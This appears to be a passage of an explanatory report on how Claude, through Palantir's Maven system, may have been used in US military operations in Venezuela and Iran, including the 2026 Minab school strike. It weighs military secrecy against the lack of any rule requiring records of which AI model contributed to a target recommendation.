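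The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing how Southern Command selects targets, but that review covers boats attacked in a separate operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats*.

| Who | When they learned of Claude's role | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | After the raid, exact date unknown | An executive asked Palantir; the answer is unknown |
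| Palantir (integrator) | Unknown | It supplied the platform; what its staff could see is unknown |
| Congress | By February 13 at the latest | Press reports; any earlier secret briefing is unknown |
| Inspector general | Unknown | No announced review of the raid |
| Press | By February 13 | Anonymous sources |
| Public | February 13 | Press reports |

### The air campaign against Iran

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the bombing of Iran began. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used it anyway, according to the Wall Street Journal. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of uses: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

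The Washington Post reported that the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, which contained Claude. According to The News International, three people familiar with Maven told the Post that it helped find and prioritise targets in real time. Reece (2026) reproduces a passage in which two of the Post's sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The Decoder later wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which seems to confuse the number suggested with the number struck.

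"Target identification" could mean several things. Maven's older components can spot a missile launcher in a satellite image without a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and did not recommend targets. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) similarly describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. On these accounts, an officer might have asked Claude for everything known about a building that another part of Maven had picked out. The Post's phrase "powered by Claude" suggests a larger role but doesn't separate the model's work from the rest of the system's.

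The military has confirmed that it used AI in the campaign. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that "advanced AI tools" were cutting work that used to take hours or days down to seconds. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not identify any system. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said his teams used AI "every single day", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

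Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, was more specific, but about a different model. According to The Debrief, he wrote that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the campaign, and he credited the "Grok Gov Model" with the efficiency gain. This is the clearest official statement linking a named model to strikes. If he meant the first four days, his statement is hard to reconcile with the press accounts, because Maven reportedly relied on Claude then. Stanley may have meant a later period, or Maven may have used both models.

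Congress received less detail in public. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat, including over 2,000 on command-and-control sites, but does not mention AI or Maven.

### The school in Minab

The February 28 strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 155 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at 157, including 123 children. Other counts are as high as 175.

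On March 7 Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. According to ProPublica, the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By March 11 a preliminary military investigation had found the US at fault. In May Cooper told a House committee that this was the only one of 39 reported strikes on civilian sites that "correlated with a U.S. strike", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He also said the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which made the investigation more complex.

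Press reports based on leaks from the investigation point to old intelligence as the main cause. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. Later reviews of the site did not correct the database either. Twenty-five senators cited these press reports in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

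Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets had displayed warnings that its intelligence was out of date. Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Whether AI contributed is less certain. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who build target lists were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The sources thought better use of software might have prevented the strike, since comparing satellite images or even searching the internet could have revealed the school.

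In October Bloomberg reported a more direct role for Maven, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

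These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven may have turned it into a recommendation that staff did not check properly. But the evidence for Maven's role is still anonymous and second-hand, and it does not show that Claude was involved. Maven could have recommended the site from its database entry without using a language model.

Human checks were also limited. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike. Cooper told lawmakers that nine of the ten people who did this work at Central Command had moved to other positions, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Even a full team might have missed the error if it had relied on the same database, but its job included checking for schools near targets.

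### What Anthropic's chief executive knew

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Dario Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said he did not know whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic has no access to what users type on classified networks, so "we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He still thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

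The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) argues that these statements are hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether the user obeyed its rules. Amodei may have been relying on the military's public assurances that humans make the decisions, which would be a reasonable basis for an opinion but would mean he was taking the customer's word for it. David Petraeus, a retired general, was also giving an opinion rather than a finding when he said in October that he believed a person had made the final call.

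A human decision can also be a weak safeguard. The military struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, and planners had spent weeks preparing, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Still, the pace makes it clear why Jack Shanahan, who created Project Maven, worries about the quality of the decisions. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop.

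| Who | Use of AI in the Iran campaign | Any AI role in the school strike |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | In June, Amodei did not know exactly how the military had used Claude | Unknown to Amodei in June |
| Palantir (integrator) | It built Maven; when and how it learned of Claude's specific uses is unknown | Unknown |
| Congress | By March, from press reports and Cooper's video; any secret briefing is unknown | Members asked in March; no answer is public |
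| Inspector general | Began overseeing the war in May; what the office learned about AI is unknown | Unknown |
| Press | By early March, from anonymous sources | In October, sources said Maven had recommended the site; Claude's role is unknown |
| Public | By early March, from press reports; on March 11, from Cooper, who named no system | October press reports; no official findings |

### Secrecy or a missing duty to report

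Ordinary military secrecy could explain many of these gaps. A commander who revealed how software finds missile launchers would help the enemy hide them. An inquiry into mistakes made over several years by several offices also takes time. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was needed to examine the failures further, according to KEYT. Cooper also promised to publish an unclassified version.

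In February, before the war, the Pentagon's inspector general finished a classified evaluation of how the agency that then ran Maven was integrating it. The evaluation made one recommendation, which is also classified and remains open (Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*). In June the inspector general's office began checking what the department had done about this and other AI recommendations (Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026)).

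The inspector general also leads oversight of the Iran war and issued a first report on it in September. The summary in the Department of War OIG's *Lead Inspector General Reports* covers government activities and oversight work through June 30 and does not mention AI. Inspectors may know far more about Maven than they can publish.

The senators who wrote in July said they still had not received the investigation submitted in April. Secrecy doesn't explain that delay, because one of them, Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee, can lawfully receive secrets. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back publication until after the midterm elections, which would be a political rather than military reason for delay.

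The other explanation is that no published rule appears to require the military to record which model contributed to a target recommendation, or to tell Congress or the developer. The Senate's labelling proposal would require intelligence agencies to keep such a record with the data, but it is not yet law. Meanwhile, the military has weakened one of its systems for learning from civilian deaths. According to The Intercept (2026), an inspector general's report in May found that parts of the department had stopped funding the data platform for that work.

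If Bloomberg's sources are right, investigators evidently had records showing that Maven had recommended the school. Those records may not show which of Maven's components produced the recommendation, whether an officer asked Claude about the site, or what the model answered. Without those details, even an investigator with full access might be unable to determine Claude's role.

Overseers also have to ask about AI specifically. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March about the extent of AI use in the strikes, Albergotti reports. The senators' July letter focuses on databases, staffing and checks on targets and never mentions AI, so the Pentagon could answer it fully without saying whether a model was involved.

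The administration would probably object to a duty to tell the developer. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News. That is a good argument against giving Anthropic a say in operations, but a weaker one against telling a cleared Anthropic employee afterwards that Claude had summarised a file wrongly, because the company could use that information to fix the model.

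Secrecy is enough to explain most of what the public doesn't know about Venezuela, where even the purpose of Claude's use could reveal how the raid worked. The missing duty better explains what remains unknown about Minab, where Congress and the developer were still asking basic questions months later. The Pentagon's final report could change that assessment. If the report or a classified annex traces the recommendation to a particular model and its output, the military kept adequate records and withheld them. If the report treats Maven as a single system, investigators may never have had the information to be more specific.
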